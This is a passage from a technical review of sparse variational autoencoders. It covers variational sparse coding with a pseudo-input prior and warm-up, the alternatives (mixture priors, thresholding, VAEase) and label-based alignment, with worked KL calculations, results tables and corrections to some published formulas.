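The published prior builds on a method that Tomczak and Welling described in 2018. It adds pseudo-inputs, which are artificial inputs whose pixels start out arbitrary and change during training along with the network's weights. The encoder used for real images also computes means, variances and spike probabilities for each pseudo-input. Tomczak and Welling used the average of the pseudo-inputs' distributions as the prior. Tonolini and colleagues instead train a small classifier that assigns each real image to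 one pseudo-input, and compare the image's code with that pseudo-input's code alone. The exact formula still works this way, but it would not work for an average of many distributions. The ELBO experiments used 20 pseudo-inputs.

Let μᵤ, σᵤ and γᵤ be the chosen pseudo-input's values for a given dimension. The KL divergence for that dimension is

γ · [ln(σᵤ/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μᵤ)²)/(2σᵤ²) − ½] + γ ln(γ/γᵤ) + (1 − γ) ln((1 − γ)/(1 − γᵤ)).

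The formula printed in the 2019 paper omits the squares on σ and σᵤ that appear here in σ² and 2σᵤ². This must be an error, because a KL divergence cannot be negative, and with a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the printed slab term equals −0.19 for μ = 0 and σ = 2. The corresponding formula in Solomon and colleagues' paper, for a fixed prior, has the squares.

Nothing so far makes the pseudo-inputs sparse, so the objective has a third term that does:

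E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ q(z | xᵤ)) − J · KL(γ̄ᵤ ‖ α).

Here J is the number of latent dimensions, and γ̄ᵤ is the chosen pseudo-input's average spike probability across these dimensions. The last term pulls this average towards α.

In a model with 60 latent dimensions and α = 0.01, an image of a boot might need 6 dimensions fully on and the other 54 fully off. Under the fixed prior, the spike penalty is 6 × 4.61 + 54 × 0.01, or about 28.2 nats, and it is the same for any image that uses six dimensions, whichever six they are. Under the published prior, if the boot's pseudo-input has the same six dimensions on, the boot's spike penalty relative to the pseudo-input is zero. The pseudo-input's average spike probability is 0.1, so the third term is 60 × 0.14, or about 8.7 nats. The total is 19.5 nats lower than under the fixed prior, which is roughly the information needed to specify which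 6 of the 60 dimensions are on.

Images assigned to the same pseudo-input can therefore share a pattern of active dimensions with little KL penalty, and departing from it increases the penalty. If the pseudo-input gives a dimension γᵤ = 0.01, turning it fully on for an image adds 4.6 nats, as does turning it fully off when γᵤ = 0.99. With 20 pseudo-inputs, at most 20 sharply defined patterns have a low penalty. The fixed prior gives every dimension the same probability of being on for every image, so the encoder alone determines which ones are active.

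This bias is useful if the data fall into groups that share attributes, as clothes do. But the classifier uses no labels, so its groups may not match categories that people recognise. When Tonolini and colleagues averaged the spike probabilities by class, the averages overlapped more for similar garments than for different ones, which fits the design of the prior.

One complication is that the classifier uses the image to choose the prior, while the ELBO strictly requires a prior that does not depend on the input. A valid bound can be recovered by treating the prior as the average over all 20 pseudo-inputs. That average is at least one twentieth of the chosen component, so subtracting ln 20, or 3.0 nats, from the ELBO gives a valid lower bound. The objective omits this correction.

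The classifier's outputs for the 20 pseudo-inputs add up to 1. Each output passes through a steep curve centred on 0.5, which turns 0.7 into almost exactly 1 and 0.3 into almost exactly 0, and the results weight the KL divergences. If no output exceeds 0.5, all the weights are close to zero and the KL term nearly disappears. Anyone who implements the formula as written should check that one output exceeds 0.5 for each image.

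### Collapse, and a warm-up to prevent it

A spike-and-slab prior allows adaptive sparsity but does not guarantee it. Tonolini and colleagues found that training with a very low α tends to end in what they call dimensionality collapse, in which a few latent dimensions hold most of the information and the rest are zero for almost every input. The model was designed to avoid this kind of fixed sparsity.

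The penalties calculated above suggest why. Early in training, no dimension has a meaning. If one happens to be on often, the decoder has many chances to learn what its values stand for, which makes the dimension more useful and keeps it on. A dimension with γ = 0.01 reaches the decoder in only 1% of draws, so the decoder learns little from it, and switching it on still helps too little to outweigh the penalty. Adding information to a dimension that is already on avoids the 4.6-nat penalty, so the dimensions that were often on early keep gaining information.

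The remedy is a warm-up phase that starts with the slab carrying no information. During training, the encoder's slab for each dimension has mean λμ and variance λσ² + 1 − λ, where λ rises from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 the slab is a standard normal distribution for every image, so a dimension that is on sends the decoder a random number. The decoder can use only the fact that this number isn't zero, so the encoder has to distinguish a boot from a dress by switching on different dimensions for each, as in a binary code.

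As λ rises, the values of the active dimensions start to give the decoder information about the image. For a dimension with μ = 2 and σ² = 0.01, the slab has mean 1 and variance 0.505 at λ = 0.5, so the decoder gets a rough idea of the value. At λ = 1, the slab uses the encoder's mean and variance. By then, different kinds of image already have different patterns of active dimensions, which they will ideally keep. In the ELBO experiments, λ stayed at 0 for 15,000 training steps, rose to 1 over the next 5,000, and stayed there for 50,000 more.

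The warm-up and the pseudo-input prior have somewhat opposing effects. While λ is 0, the codes for two boots can differ only in which dimensions are on, but the prior gives a lower penalty when the same dimensions are on for both. The final pattern of active dimensions is a compromise, and how finely it distinguishes inputs probably depends on the length of the warm-up and the number of pseudo-inputs.

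Experiments by Solomon and colleagues indicate what may happen without these two components. Their model used the same learned prior probability α for all inputs and was trained without the warm-up. It had to reconstruct lung scans from simulated X-ray measurements. An average of 1,383 of the 4,096 latent dimensions were on for each scan, but which ones were on hardly depended on the scan. Across the test set, a dimension's spike probability had an average standard deviation of only 0.008, compared with 0.178 for its mean. In a second problem, inferring the starting temperatures of a heated surface from later ones, the figures were 0.0014 and 0.131.

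Most of the spike probabilities for the scans were near 1 or near 0.3. If they had been exactly 1 or 0.3, about 220 dimensions would have been on in every draw, along with about 1,160 others chosen at random each time. Such a code would count as sparse by its number of nonzero values, even though the probabilities are the same for every scan.

Solomon and colleagues think their simplifications are the likely cause, which would support the original design. They did not train a version with the missing components for comparison, so the evidence is indirect. They also took the spike probabilities from an extra network that predicts the scan's code from the X-ray measurements. Training that network on squared error encourages it to predict averages, which would flatten any differences the encoder itself might have made between scans.

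"Variational Sparse Coding" also reports that a dimension with a high spike probability, γ, did not always matter for the reconstruction. With too little pressure towards sparsity, some dimensions were always on and contributed little. A high γ is therefore a first indication that a dimension carries information about an input, and one should confirm it by changing the dimension and measuring the effect on the output.

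### The ELBO comparison with β-VAE

Tonolini and colleagues compared their model with β-VAEs on two data sets, Fashion-MNIST and UCI HAR, to see how much sparsity worsens the training objective. UCI HAR consists of filtered motion-sensor signals from mobile phones that people wore while walking, climbing stairs, sitting, standing or lying down, with 561 numbers per example.

All models had 60 latent dimensions and hidden layers of 3,000 units. The researchers varied β for the β-VAE and α for the sparse model, and repeated every setting five times with different random seeds. Each model trained for 70,000 steps in total, in batches of 500 examples. The sparse model used a learning rate of 0.001 during its warm-up and 0.0001 afterwards, while the β-VAE started at 0.0001.

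The sparse model's ELBO was in the same range as those of the β-VAEs and the standard VAE on both data sets. It fell as α fell, and the β-VAE's fell as β rose. Both changes restrict what the code can contain, because a lower α increases the penalty for switching a dimension on and a higher β increases the penalty on all information in the code.

The result shows that a VAE can have a sparse code without fitting the data drastically worse. It does not establish which of the two methods is better, because values of α don't correspond to values of β, and either model can look better if a mild setting of it is compared with a severe setting of the other. The sparse model may also have had an advantage of up to 3 nats because the penalty for choosing a pseudo-input was omitted. Tonolini and colleagues examined readability separately, using drawings of faces with known attributes and, for photographs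 and images of clothes, altering single dimensions.

### What the 2019 replication covered

De la Fuente and Aduviri (2019), in *[Re] Variational Sparse Coding*, rebuilt the model from its written description and repeated the experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. They concluded that reproducing the work was "overall possible". Their paper appeared in May 2019 in *ReScience C*, a journal for replications, two months before the UAI conference.

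The replication was based on the ICLR submission, so its result supports the version with the fixed prior. It didn't test the published model's pseudo-inputs or classifier, or include the comparison on UCI HAR.

According to Aduviri's web page for *[Re] Variational Sparse Coding*, the original submission claimed that sparse codes improved the accuracy of classifiers trained on them and that the model was much less sensitive to the number of latent dimensions. The replicators, De la Fuente and Aduviri, proposed ways to improve the model when generating samples, traversing the latent space and classifying inputs. None of these tasks directly measures whether a dimension has one meaning. Plushcap's *June 2019 Summaries* (2019) reports that, in an interview with the software company Comet, they recommended adding disentanglement metrics.

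In the same interview, they said that the description they worked from lacked some details on the batch size and on how to set the initial weights, and that they reproduced the results after contacting the original researchers. They also had trouble tuning the model's settings and keeping its calculations numerically stable. The supplement to the UAI version gives the batch size, the learning rates and the length of each training phase.

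The KL formula can cause numerical errors because it multiplies ln(1 − γ) by 1 − γ. At γ = 1, which the published encoder produces for any positive raw output, the logarithm is infinite and the other factor is zero. A computer then returns an error value unless the programmer limits γ to slightly less than 1. Under the published prior, the KL term can also become infinite when a pseudo-input has γᵤ equal to 0 or 1 and an image has a different γ.

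Sparsity and reconstruction quality were still hard to balance in 2026. In their lung-scan experiment, Solomon and colleagues varied the weight on the sparse model's KL term from 0.001 to 1. High weights produced very sparse codes but blurry reconstructions, while low weights produced sharper images but lost the sparsity. Since the settings that control α also affect how many dimensions are on, they recommend tuning those settings and the KL weight together. They also found that the number of active dimensions did not always predict reconstruction error well, so the error alone is not enough to choose the sparsity level.

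## Other ways to let the active dimensions vary with the input

The random on/off switch in variational sparse coding makes the model hard to train, and other designs aim for adaptive sparsity without one. They differ in whether an inactive dimension is exactly zero, what determines the number of active dimensions, and what can go wrong during training.

### A prior with a narrow peak at zero

Mathieu and colleagues kept the ordinary Gaussian encoder and changed the prior. In each dimension, their prior mixes two Gaussians centred on zero, a narrow one with variance 0.05 for "off" and the usual one with variance 1 for "on". They put 80% of the weight on the narrow Gaussian and used 50 latent dimensions, so a draw from the prior has about 10 dimensions on. If the variance of the narrow Gaussian shrinks to zero, this becomes a spike-and-slab prior.

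With a variance of 0.05, an inactive dimension is close to zero but still noisy. In the earlier example of a linear decoder and a dimension for the crossbar on a 7, that dimension adds about 2.3 nats to an ordinary VAE's loss on every image without a crossbar. Under the mixture prior, it adds at least 1.1 nats or so. In variational sparse coding with α = 0.01, switching the dimension off adds 0.01 nats. A narrow peak therefore reduces the loss from encoding rare attributes, but by much less than an exact zero does.

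The KL term compares each image's code with the new prior separately, so the codes of all images together can still have a different shape from the prior. Mathieu and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the difference between the prior and the pooled codes, which they estimated from samples with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. Comparing whole codes made the gradients too noisy to use, even with very large batches, so they compared one dimension at a time.

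Each dimension could still match the prior if a fifth of the images had every dimension on and the rest had every dimension off. They argue that the need for good reconstructions rules this out, because codes near zero overlap too much to hold much information, so every image needs at least a few dimensions away from zero.

They measured sparsity with the Hoyer score. For a code z with d dimensions, it is

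(√d − ‖z‖₁/‖z‖₂) / (√d − 1),

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖z‖₂ is the length of the vector. The score is 1 if a single dimension is nonzero and 0 if all dimensions have the same size. A code with 10 equal nonzero values out of 50 scores 0.64, and one with 50 values drawn from a bell curve scores about 0.24. Before computing the score, they rescaled each dimension to have a standard deviation of 1 across the data set. Without this step, an ordinary VAE that never uses half of its dimensions would look sparse.

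On Fashion-MNIST, the mixture prior with the matching penalty gave substantially sparser codes than a Gaussian prior, averaged over eight trained networks per setting. Without the penalty, the gain in sparsity was much smaller. Reconstruction was generally no worse, although very heavy matching penalties degraded it slightly. Sparsity fell when the weight β on the KL term was too low or too high. In a network with a matching penalty weight of 1,000 and β = 1, trousers, dresses and shirts mostly used different dimensions.

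### A separate prior variance for every input

Sadeghi and Magron (2022), in *A Sparsity-promoting Dictionary Model for Variational Autoencoders*, avoid mixtures altogether. Their prior is a single bell curve centred on zero in each dimension, but its variance is different for every input and training adjusts it. For given encoder outputs, the variance that minimises the KL divergence is μ² + σ². Substituting this into the KL formula gives a penalty of

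½ ln(1 + μ²/σ²)

per dimension. An ordinary VAE penalises a dimension with μ = 0 and little noise, because its σ² is far from 1. Here the penalty is zero for any σ² as long as μ = 0, so the encoder can reduce both the mean and the noise of an unneeded dimension to almost nothing for free.

The formula also favours concentrating information in a few dimensions. With σ² = 0.01, the penalty is 2.3 nats for one dimension with a mean of 1, but 3.9 nats in total for two dimensions with means of 0.71. The model has no sparsity level to set, but its latent values only approach zero without reaching it. The penalty does not change if μ and σ grow by the same factor, so it does not fix the scale of the code. Each training example has its own prior, so there is no common prior from which to draw codes for new data.

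The full model inserts a fixed matrix D, called a dictionary, between the code and the decoder. The encoder produces a sparse code a, and the decoder receives Da, a weighted sum of the dictionary's columns. Sadeghi and Magron used cosine waves as the columns. Interpreting the model's sparse dimensions requires changing entries of a, since Da is usually dense.

They tested it on about eight hours of recorded English speech from 56 speakers. With 64 latent dimensions and no dictionary (D was the identity matrix), the model had a Hoyer score of 0.73 and a speech quality score of 3.45 out of 4.5. The ordinary VAE scored 0.56 and 3.26, and the best of three settings of variational sparse coding scored 0.65 and 3.32.

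The sparsity scores are hard to interpret because the formula in the paper omits the rescaling that Mathieu and colleagues used. The ordinary VAE's score rose from 0.40 to 0.56 when the code grew from 32 to 64 dimensions. A model that used the same 25 dimensions for every input and left the others at zero would score about 0.36 and 0.57, so fixed sparsity could explain most of that rise. The same doubt applies to the new model's score of 0.73. Sadeghi and Magron call its code interpretable, but they measured only speech quality, intelligibility and sparsity.

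### Exact zeros from a threshold

In *Variational Sparse Coding with Learned Thresholding*, Fallah and Rozell (2022) obtain exact zeros by adjusting each value after it is sampled. The encoder draws a value from a bell curve or from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. If the value is within a threshold t of the mean μ, the model replaces it with zero. Otherwise, the model moves it towards the mean by t. With μ = 2 and t = 0.5, a draw of 2.3 becomes 0 and a draw of 2.8 becomes 2.3.

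For a Laplace distribution, the result is exactly a spike-and-slab distribution. The dimension is on with probability e^(−t/b), where b is the width of the Laplace distribution. With b = 0.1 and t = 0.23, a dimension is on in 10% of draws.

This probability does not depend on the mean. If the threshold is fixed at 0.23, the encoder can make a dimension more likely to be on only by widening the distribution. A 90% chance requires b = 2.2, which makes the dimension very noisy. Fallah and Rozell also trained versions in which the encoder infers a threshold for each input and dimension. A threshold of 0.01 is enough for a 90% chance when b = 0.1. In their experiments, learned thresholds tended to increase the number of active dimensions.

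Thresholding makes training difficult because when it sets a value to zero, the reconstruction term sends no gradient back to the encoder for that dimension, while the KL term still pulls the dimension towards the prior. The gradients became undefined in all three training runs with one draw per input, and every dimension collapsed in all three runs with 20 draws. Fallah and Rozell avoided these failures with straight-through estimation, which here meant leaving the threshold out of the gradient. About 4% of dimensions then collapsed to the prior, and none was zero for nearly every input.

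Codes drawn for the same image can still have different active dimensions. To reduce this, they drew 20 or 100 codes per image during training and updated the networks using only the code with the best objective value. This biases the ELBO estimate, but the trained encoders reused the same dimensions across draws more often than encoders trained on the average of all codes.

The comparison used 16 by 16 patches of Olshausen and Field's nature photographs, with 256 latent dimensions, a linear decoder and about 10% of dimensions active. The main score (lower is better) combined reconstruction error with a penalty on the absolute values of the code. With one latent sample per patch, the thresholded Laplace model scored 198 and a spike-and-slab model 252. An iterative solver that searched for each patch's code separately scored 101.

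The ranking of the two VAEs reversed on a loss based on a tight bound on the data's log-likelihood, with the spike-and-slab model at 0.24 and the thresholded model at 0.93. One likely reason is that the thresholded model applies its KL penalty to the distribution before thresholding, while the decoder receives the thresholded values. The spike-and-slab model approximated the switch differently from Tonolini and colleagues' model, so neither ranking applies to their original model.

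A deterministic selector removes the variation between draws. Sadeghi and Magron describe a 2021 model of this kind by Miao and colleagues, in which a function multiplies the latent vector entry by entry to deactivate some dimensions. An entropy-based penalty controls how many remain active. This approach adds another component and another setting to tune.

### VAEase: using the encoder's noise as a gate

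The encoder of an ordinary VAE already indicates which dimensions are active for an input, since σ is close to 0 for an active dimension and close to 1 for an inactive one. The decoder never receives σ, however, only a value drawn with that much noise. VAEase, the model that Lu and colleagues presented in 2025, multiplies each latent value by 1 − σ before it reaches the decoder:

z̃ = (1 − σ) · z, with z = μ + σε.

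The decoder receives 90% of the value of an active dimension with σ = 0.1 and 1% of the value of an inactive one with σ = 0.99. In the inactive dimension, noise with a standard deviation of about 1 therefore shrinks to about 0.01. The value becomes exactly zero only at σ = 1. The change adds no parameters to the network and no setting for the sparsity level.

With a linear decoder, the reconstruction error due to noise in dimension j changes from σⱼ²‖wⱼ‖²/2s² to

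σⱼ²(1 − σⱼ)² ‖wⱼ‖² / 2s²,

where wⱼ is the dimension's column of decoder weights and s² is the variance of the decoder's noise. (One formula in the paper's appendix has 1 − σ² in place of (1 − σ)², which does not follow from the definition of the gate.) This error vanishes at both σ = 0 and σ = 1. The decoder can therefore keep its weights for rarely used dimensions, as in variational sparse coding.

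In the crossbar example, switching the dimension off for an image without a crossbar added 50 nats to the loss in the ordinary VAE. In VAEase, switching it off adds nothing, while leaving it on adds about 2.2 nats. Between these two states, the added loss peaks at about 3.5 nats near σ = 0.47. Gradient-based training could therefore leave an unneeded dimension on, because it lowers the loss in small steps and each small increase in σ from the on state raises the loss.

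Lu and colleagues explain why giving σ to the decoder as an extra input fails. The values of σ contain no noise, so the encoder could store the whole image in them and the decoder could ignore z. Reconstruction would become almost perfect while the KL penalty stayed bounded, and nothing in this solution would favour sparsity.

Because the gate uses σ, which comes from the input, one cannot draw a code from the prior and decode it as in an ordinary VAE. The objective is also no longer strictly a lower bound on log p(x). Lu and colleagues accept these limitations because they want a sparse autoencoder and are not trying to generate new data.

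| Design | Source of the zero | Exact? | What sets the number of active dimensions | What can fail in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational sparse coding | Random switch | Nearly, with a steep curve | Prior probability α and the encoder | A few dimensions take over |
| Narrow peak in the prior | Encoder moves values into the peak | No | Weight of the peak and of the matching penalty | Matching whole codes gives noisy gradients |
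| Prior variance per input | Encoder shrinks mean and noise | No | Encoder | Scale of the code can drift |
| Thresholded samples | Cut-off around the mean | Yes | Fixed or learned threshold | True gradient leads to collapse |
| VAEase | Factor 1 − σ | No, except at σ = 1 | Encoder | Unneeded dimensions may stay on |

### What the VAEase theorem guarantees

Lu and colleagues proved that VAEase can find the right number of active dimensions for data that lie on several manifolds. A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or a curved sheet, and its dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. The theorem assumes that:

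- a smooth, reversible map can flatten each manifold onto ordinary space of the same dimension, and at most one manifold is a single point;
- each manifold holds a positive share of the data, and no lower-dimensional part of it does;
- the code has at least as many latent dimensions as all the manifolds' dimensions added together;
- the encoder's mean and the decoder are Lipschitz functions, which means that their outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in their inputs;
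- the model is at the global optimum of its objective, and the decoder's noise variance s² tends to zero.

The manifolds may overlap. Under these conditions, the reconstruction error tends to zero, and for almost every data point the number of active dimensions equals the dimension of the manifold it lies on. The proof constructs a solution that gives each manifold its own block of latent dimensions, then shows that no other solution can have a substantially lower loss.

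An ordinary VAE has no such guarantee. The paper's counterexample is a VAE with one latent dimension, fitted to data in which many observations are the same point on a line and the rest are spread along the line. The repeated point should need no active dimension. But if the dimension is inactive for that point, the decoder receives noise from the whole prior and has to return the same point almost every time, which leaves too few latent values to describe the rest of the line.

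The theorem guarantees only the number of active dimensions, which does not ensure that they can be read. Two points on the same manifold may use different dimensions, and the theorem places no condition on what each dimension encodes. For example, two dimensions that both mix thickness and slant can satisfy it as well as two that encode them separately.

Training may also fail to reach the global optimum. A second theorem addresses this in a simple case, with one data point and a linear decoder that has fixed directions and learned scales. The VAEase loss then has a single minimum, apart from changes of sign, while a comparable sparse autoencoder can have 2ᵈ minima for d-dimensional data. The theorem does not cover decoder weights shared by many inputs, where the hump in the crossbar example can appear.

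### Counting dimensions in practice

Lu and colleagues also trained three SAEs on the two artificial data sets with known dimensions from the earlier comparison with ordinary VAEs. One SAE penalises the absolute values of the latents, another penalises their logarithms, and the third keeps only the k largest values for each input. The table lists the number of active dimensions for each subspace or surface.

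| Data | True dimensions | VAEase | VAE | SAE, absolute values | SAE, logarithms | SAE, k largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subspace 1 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Flat subspace 2 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Flat subspace 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Curved surface 1 | 5 | 5 | 17 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Curved surface 2 | 5 | 5 | 21 | 26 | 28 | 12 |
| Curved surface 3 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 39 | 39 | 18 |
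| Curved surface 4 | 10 | 11 | 19 | 29 | 31 | 19 |

VAEase's counts were off by at most one in every case. To get these counts, Lu and colleagues averaged σ (or, for the SAEs, the size of the latent values) over new points from each subspace, then split the dimensions into an active and an inactive group. The SAE that kept exactly 4 values per point could have a count of 10 because the average covered many points, and different points in the same subspace used different dimensions.

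Real data have no known dimension to compare with, so the researchers asked how few active dimensions a model needs for a given reconstruction error. The image models had 32 latent dimensions. The researchers also recorded about 2.1 million internal activation vectors, each with 512 numbers, from a Pythia language model as it processed text. They trained models with 300 latent dimensions and linear decoders on these vectors. They also used 200,000 text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole passages, from a Yelp data set. The table gives the average number of active dimensions, with the reconstruction error in brackets.

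| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Language-model activations | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, absolute values | 19.1 (10.4) | 19.0 (8.69) | 38.2 (46.2) | 61.9 (0.224) |
| SAE, logarithms | 18.5 (9.84) | 17.8 (8.95) | 58.2 (45.1) | 56.0 (0.230) |
| SAE, k largest | 16.0 (10.1) | 15.0 (8.11) | 30.0 (45.1) | 30.0 (0.217) |
| VAE | 18.0 (9.81) | 18.1 (8.42) | 87.9 (48.0) | 90.0 (0.277) |
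| VAEase | 16.2 (9.71) | 12.4 (8.39) | 22.5 (39.5) | 16.7 (0.187) |

On the language-model activations, VAEase used about a quarter as many dimensions as the VAE and had a lower error. On MNIST it saved fewer than two dimensions. To check that the inactive dimensions were dispensable, Lu and colleagues removed dimensions one after another from the Fashion-MNIST models. VAEase's error stayed flat until fewer dimensions remained than in the VAE or the two SAEs with penalties, then rose sharply.

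A test on artificial digits also gives some support to the MNIST count of 16.2. The researchers trained an image generator on MNIST and used it to produce 500,000 digits. The generator makes each digit from 16 random numbers, so the digits have at most 16 dimensions. VAEase estimated 14.9, while two methods based on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, estimated 106 and 170.

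A model can activate few dimensions per image and still activate nearly the same ones for every image. Lu and colleagues took pairs of images and counted the dimensions that were active for one image but not the other. On MNIST, the average was 0.31 for two images of the same digit and 0.49 for two images of different digits. About 16 dimensions were active per image, so the active set was almost fixed, even though the model was designed to let it vary. On Fashion-MNIST, the averages were 0.68 within a class and 2.11 between classes. The active set therefore varied more, and it reflected the type of garment even though training used no labels.

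Lu and colleagues counted dimensions in all these experiments but did not interpret them. They mention as motivation that fewer dimensions may be easier to explain, and they state that explaining language models is outside the scope of their work. Their results show that VAEase can describe an input with fewer numbers at a similar or lower error. They did not test whether a person could name what any of the 22.5 active dimensions of a language-model activation encodes.

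### A spike-and-slab model from 2026

Researchers also still use the original spike-and-slab code. In vsPAIR, Solomon and colleagues apply it to inverse problems, which involve recovering a hidden quantity from indirect and noisy measurements, such as an image of the lungs from X-ray data. An ordinary VAE encodes the measurements, a sparse VAE encodes the images to be recovered, and a third network maps the first code to the second. Drawing several codes for the same measurements gives several plausible images, and the differences between them indicate how uncertain the result is.

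Solomon and colleagues assume a general link between sparsity and interpretability. They cite Tonolini and colleagues for the claim that sparse VAEs typically give more interpretable and disentangled codes, and reason that sparsity concentrates a model's capacity on the most meaningful factors. They report a narrower result from their own experiments, that active dimensions correspond to the main features of a reconstruction and that the uncertainty lies in those features.

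The spike probabilities in their lung-scan experiment are nearly constant, so a reader learns almost nothing about a particular patient's lungs from knowing which dimensions are on. The experiment therefore gives this narrower claim little support. The values of those dimensions could still track features of the scan, but a reader would have to work out what each value means, as in an ordinary VAE.

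## Making inputs of one class use the same dimensions

Tonolini and colleagues trained their model on Fashion-MNIST with 60 latent dimensions and α = 0.01, encoded all the test images, and averaged each dimension's spike probability γ within each class. T-shirts and shirts mostly had high averages in the same dimensions, while T-shirts and trousers had high averages in different ones. A second model, trained on motion-sensor signals from UCI HAR, also used similar dimensions for similar activities. Spike probabilities varied far more between kinds of clothing in Fashion-MNIST than between the lung scans in Solomon and colleagues' study.

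Neither model used labels during training. The researchers used them only afterwards, to sort the test data into rows, so the resemblance between T-shirts and shirts comes from the images. The pseudo-input prior, which encourages shared patterns of active dimensions, probably strengthened this resemblance. Tonolini and colleagues did not quantify the overlap.

Other sparse models produce similar maps without labels. Mathieu and colleagues averaged the magnitude of the latent values for three Fashion-MNIST classes, then changed two of the dimensions that stood out. Dimension 49 controlled the gap between trouser legs, and dimension 30 controlled the width of the top or collar of dresses. *Learning Sparse Latent Representations for Generator Model* (2022) describes a model that has no encoder and searches for each image's code by following gradients. It used only a few of its 30 latent dimensions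 for each class of garment, whereas a comparable model without sparsity used most of them. The map in that paper averages the latent values with their signs, which can be misleading because a dimension with a value of +2 for half of the dresses and −2 for the other half averages zero and looks inactive.

### What a class average hides

An average spike probability can also be misleading. Suppose a dimension averages 0.5 for bags. Every bag may have γ = 0.5, in which case the dimension is on in half of the draws for each bag and its state carries no information about that bag. Or γ may be 1 for bags with a handle and 0 for bags without one, which is what someone reading the code would hope for. The heat map shows the same shade of grey in both cases. The standard deviation of γ within the class would distinguish them, since it is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

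Pairs of dimensions are even harder to interpret. Suppose dimensions A and B each average 0.5 for boots. They could be duplicates, with A setting the heel height of some boots and B setting it for the rest. They could also encode different attributes, such as laces and a zip, with each boot having one or the other. A blurred row in a heat map is therefore not necessarily a fault. Duplicates make a code harder to read, because a person has to find out which dimension holds the heel height for each boot, but separate dimensions for laces and zips make it easier to read.

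### A penalty on disagreement

Sangari Abiz and colleagues see such variation within a class as a weakness of variational sparse coding. The model chooses active dimensions for each image separately, and they argue that nothing guarantees two similar images will use the same ones. They therefore add a penalty for every pair of same-class images whose spike probabilities differ.

The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average. For one dimension, let a and b be the spike probabilities of the two images, and let m = (a + b)/2. The penalty is

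JS(a, b) = ½[a ln(a/m) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − m))] + ½[b ln(b/m) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − m))].

The formula printed in the paper has an error in its last logarithm, where the numerator should be 1 − b instead of 1 − a. For spike probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the printed version gives −0.62, although a Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot be negative. The correct value is 0.37 nats. For 0.9 and 0.8 it is only 0.01 nats, so the penalty is slight for small differences and large mainly when a dimension is likely to be on for one image and off for another.

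The Jensen–Shannon divergence is largest when one value is 1 and the other is 0, where it equals ln 2, or 0.69 nats. An ordinary KL divergence would be infinite there, and it would also depend on which image came first. Sangari Abiz and colleagues chose the Jensen–Shannon form because it is symmetric and has an upper limit, which they expected to keep training stable.

The penalty for a pair of images is the sum over all latent dimensions. In each training batch, the method averages this sum over the pairs within each class and then averages the results over the classes. The full loss is

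L = L(sparse coding) + λ · L(alignment),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. On MNIST, λ rose gradually during training. On Fashion-MNIST, the penalty began only after epoch 45, so the network had already formed its own patterns of active dimensions by then. After training, the encoder needs no labels, because it computes γ from the image alone.

The alignment term alone does not favour different dimensions for different classes. It is zero if all images in the data set have the same spike probabilities, as they would under fixed sparsity. It is also zero if every boot has γ = 0.5 in every dimension. The rest of the loss has to make the spike probabilities differ between boots and shirts and push them towards 0 or 1.

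### What the dimensions controlled

Training with the penalty gave much clearer heat maps on both data sets. Some dimensions were active for every digit, and others for only a few. The researchers used latent traversals to find out what the dimensions did in this model and in a variational sparse coding model trained without the penalty. The table lists the dimensions they described in the two MNIST models.

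| Dimension | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None described | Stroke thickness, all digits |
| 5 | Possibly thickness, 4 and 9 | None described |
| 6 | None described | Height of the stroke crossing, 4 and 9 |
| 7 | None described | Curvature and shape, some digits |
| 18 | Slant, all digits | Slant, all digits |
| 20 | Size of the lower loop, 3 and 5 | Size of the lower loop, 3, 5 and 8 |
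| 22 | Vertical squeezing, all digits | Vertical squeezing, all digits |

On Fashion-MNIST, dimension 10 of the aligned model controlled the length of upper-body garments, and dimension 28 controlled how prominent the heel was on boots, sandals and sneakers. In the appendix's examples, dimension 19 controlled the width or tightness of some clothes, dimension 8 controlled details of upper garments' shape, and dimension 30 controlled the thickness or elevation of the sole. A higher heel normally raises the shoe, so dimensions 28 and 30 may partly encode the same property. In the model without alignment, dimensions 1 and 22 were active for all classes, but changing them did not reveal an attribute common to all garments.

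Sangari Abiz and colleagues also compared average spike probabilities between classes. The pattern for the digit 9 was closest to those for 1, 4 and 7. On Fashion-MNIST, the correlations were highest between classes of the same category, such as the three kinds of footwear.

### How much the labels explain

The researchers supplied the labels and penalised the network whenever two images of one class had different active dimensions, so the clearer heat maps cannot count as a discovery about digits or clothes. The fall in the penalty during training shows that the optimisation worked. A network trained on arbitrary groups of images would also be pushed to use the same dimensions within each group, as far as its encoder could tell the groups apart.

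The similarity between boots and sandals is more informative, because the alignment term never compares images of different classes. But Tonolini and colleagues had already found such similarities without any labels, so alignment deserves little additional credit for this result. Dimensions that are active for every class also raise all the correlations. If two classes each use 6 of 60 dimensions and share only 2 that are always active, their patterns have a correlation of 0.26, which rises to 0.63 if they share 4. Only the differences between correlations are evidence that some classes resemble each other more than others.

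The model without alignment already had several of the attributes in the table. It encoded slant and vertical squeezing for all digits, and it had a dimension for the lower loop of a 3 or a 5. Dimensions 18, 20 and 22 have the same roles in both models. Lang and colleagues observed that numbering normally changes between training runs, so two independently trained networks would be very unlikely to match this way. The two models probably started from the same initial weights, or one may have been a continuation of the other.

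If so, the table shows fairly directly what the penalty changed. The clearest improvement is in thickness. Without alignment, the researchers found only a dimension that may have controlled thickness for 4 and 9, while the aligned model had a dimension that controlled it for all ten digits. The label "thickness" then fits that dimension for more inputs, as a readable dimension requires. Training each model several times would show whether alignment reliably has this effect or whether the aligned model happened to find a better solution.

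The baseline may also have been at a disadvantage, because the formulas Sangari Abiz and colleagues give for it use the fixed prior instead of the published version's pseudo-input prior. This could be one reason their heat map for the baseline looks less orderly than the one Tonolini and colleagues published for the same data set. A comparison with the pseudo-input version would show how much the labels add beyond what that prior achieves alone.

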